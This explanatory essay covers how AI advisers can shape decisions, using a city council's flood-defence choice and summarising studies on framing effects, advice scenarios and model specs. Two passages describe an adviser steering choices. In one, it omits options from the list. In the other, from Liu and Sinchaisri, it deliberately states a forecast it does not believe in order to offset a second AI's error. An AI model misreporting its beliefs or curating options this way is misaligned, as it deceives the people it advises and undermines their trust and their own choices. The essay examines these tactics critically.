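"Build a wall" doesn't specify the wall's height. Suppose a lower wall costs $15 million and reduces the damage from a moderate flood to $60 million, for an average total of $79 million. If the adviser forecasts $65 million for a wall, the council pays for the full height. If it forecasts $79 million, the council may decide that walls are poor value and spend as little as possible on one, which makes that forecast correct too. The adviser can choose between two accurate forecasts, and its choice affects what the city builds.

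Hudson's professor has the same problem when she orders something cheap because of a forecast that she won't enjoy her lunch. She can make her options more specific in steps by asking which cuisine she would enjoy most, then which restaurant, then which dish.

Early forecasts influence which questions she asks later, which could give forecasters an incentive to steer her search. Hudson's zero-sum scoring removes that incentive, because their expected score is zero whichever questions she asks.

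Hudson also proves that the professor needs only one comparison if a forecaster first correctly predicts which meal she will end up choosing. She then compares that meal with all the others as a group.

These guarantees depend on competing forecasters. Someone who asks a single chatbot the same questions will get more specific options, but an early answer can still eliminate the best one. For example, the two walls' totals average $72 million, so comparing "walls" with the basin, at $69 million, could rule out the $65 million wall. The council should ask about the best version of each option.

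An adviser can also steer the council by choosing which options to list. If it lists only the wall, the house barriers and demolition, the wall looks like the only sensible choice, even though none of the numbers are false. The council can guard against this by asking which options the adviser left out and why.

### The same odds in different words

Language models can give different advice when the same probability is worded differently. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 invented decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each decision came in several versions. For example, one might give a 60% chance of success and another a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

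The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. In the most common change, the answer was "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. Wording that stressed failure also raised the risk rating by 0.29 points on average. The increase was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 points when it was 80%.

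Every model was affected, from 21.6% of cases for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8% and GPT-5 at 33.4%. Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational questions, answers differed 7.1% of the time when the same prompt was repeated, compared with 34.3% when the prompts had opposite wording.

In the follow-up, telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them reduced changes from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced changes to 6.7%, about the same as the random variation. Developers could have software add the missing probability before the model answers, which seems to work better than asking the model to ignore the wording.

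The follow-up used only 32 decisions, and all seven models were older than the leading ones of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues also warn that consistent advice can still be bad advice. Most of their scenarios didn't specify what the person wanted, so there was often no right answer to compare the advice with. Even so, an adviser that describes one option by its chance of success and another by its chance of failure could bias the comparison. For the wall, it should give both the 90% chance of no flood damage and the 10% chance of $400 million in damage, and use the same format for the other options.

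### Answering only the question asked

If the council asks an adviser to choose between a wall, a basin and house barriers, an adviser that considers only those three options will miss the study and the drill. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) suggests that models often make this kind of mistake. Its author wrote four scenarios and compared the answers they wanted with those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The author spent a couple of days on the exercise and calls the conclusions very tentative.

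In one scenario, the head of an AI company has to decide whether to pause development after the safety team reports worrying but inconclusive behaviour in a new model. Competitors are rumoured to be close behind and not pausing. The models giving advice mostly analysed the strategic situation in detail and recommended what to do. They rarely questioned how the company head was making the decision or pointed out likely biases, such as overrating the company's own safety culture.

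The author wanted the models to suggest that the company could also publish its findings, ask its competitors whether they would pause too, bring in the government, or pause for 90 days with clear criteria for resuming. The author also wanted the models to ask what evidence would persuade the executive to pause, because an executive who has no answer might never pause.

The models did better in some other scenarios. When a legislative aide asked which health bills a senator should prioritise, a couple of models mentioned, but only briefly, the benefits of a pandemic preparedness bill that was unlikely to win votes. The author thought the models gave acceptable answers to a product manager who was thinking of leaving their job, but wanted them to ask more about why.

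This is weak evidence about how models behave, because one person wrote the scenarios, decided what a good answer was and judged the results. The exercise also didn't test whether the preferred answers would help anyone make better decisions. An executive who has already ruled out a pause might find the extra options tiresome. The author recognises this risk and proposes that a model widen the question only when the stakes are high or the user's view seems too narrow. To decide, the model could consider whether the user would be grateful, at the time or later.

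### Advice from several AI systems

A council member may get a forecast from the city's AI system and then ask a personal assistant such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) show in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* that the second opinion can give the first adviser a reason to misstate its forecast, even if the adviser's goal is to help the person reach the right answer.

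In the model, a person's final estimate is a weighted average of her own first guess and the advice she receives. Suppose a project will cost $60 million. The council member guesses correctly, and the city's adviser also knows the right figure, but her personal AI will say $90 million. If she weights all three equally and the adviser answers honestly, her final estimate will be $70 million. The adviser would have to say $30 million to bring her estimate back to $60 million. But if the adviser says $30 million and she doesn't consult her personal AI, her estimate will be $45 million.

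If there is a 50% chance she will consult her personal AI, the adviser minimises her average squared error by saying about $51 million. Her final estimate is then about $55 million if she doesn't consult the personal AI and $67 million if she does, both of which are wrong.

In an online experiment, 69 people made forecasts about city services. Those who saw advice from both an organisation's AI and a personal AI gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgement. Liu and Sinchaisri also tested a simple adjustment that offset the personal AI's error. It reduced the average error of the final forecasts but did not eliminate it.

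The adjustment would be risky in a list of options, because an altered number would mislead other people who read the list without consulting another AI. The adviser could instead report the number it believes and explain why other systems might give a different one. The experiment didn't test this alternative.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish guidance on how their models should behave, and some of it applies to advice. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's guidance in October 2026, based on five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should also approach questions objectively by default. It can argue for a particular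 view if a user explicitly asks, but not just because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about users who might regret a choice, such as sending an angry email. Under it, the model can raise consequences they have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By this standard, an adviser could warn the council about the wall's worst case, but it shouldn't leave the wall off the list because it expects the council to regret choosing it.

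The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already asked models to express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make informed decisions. Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The guidance also describes a goal that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully meet, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

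Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Forethought's draft guidance for models also appeals to character, suggesting that a model raise an ethical point if a person with integrity would feel they ought to, and present it openly as a separate matter. An adviser to the council might use this test to decide whether to mention the upstream farmers.

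### When to give a recommendation

The full list for the flood decision now has eight options, most with three possible outcomes. It also covers deaths, break-even points and effects on farmers. A busy council member could easily miss the figure that matters most. The adviser can shorten the list by dropping any option that is worse than another in some way and better in none, such as a longer wall that costs more and protects no more people. But the council would still have a lot to read.

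A clear recommendation can preserve most of this information if the adviser adds what would change it. For example, it could tell the council:

- Run the river study and the drill this year, then decide.
- If you have to build now, choose the wall.
- Choose the basin instead if the city could not survive a $425 million loss, or if you would pay more than about $2.7 million to prevent a death.

The council can check the conditions against its own values and what it knows about the city's finances, and ask for the full table if it disagrees. This format still works only if the adviser chooses the right conditions. If the adviser has no information about the city's promise to protect the upstream farms, it will leave that promise out, and the council may not notice.

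Time pressure strengthens the case for a recommendation. If the river will overflow tonight, the council can't build a basin or run a study, and comparing those options would take time it needs for evacuation. In Forethought's scenario about an executive dividing computing power among teams, the model first suggests a more careful process. When the executive replies that there is no time, the model recommends giving more computing power to the AI safety team and discloses that this partly reflects its view of what would benefit society.

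The same disclosure is useful when someone asks what the adviser would do in their place. Refusing to answer would withhold help they have asked for, and Forethought's draft tells the model to give a recommendation if it has enough context. But an adviser that answers only "the wall" has ranked the options by money without telling the council. It should add that it would choose the basin if it valued preventing deaths more highly.
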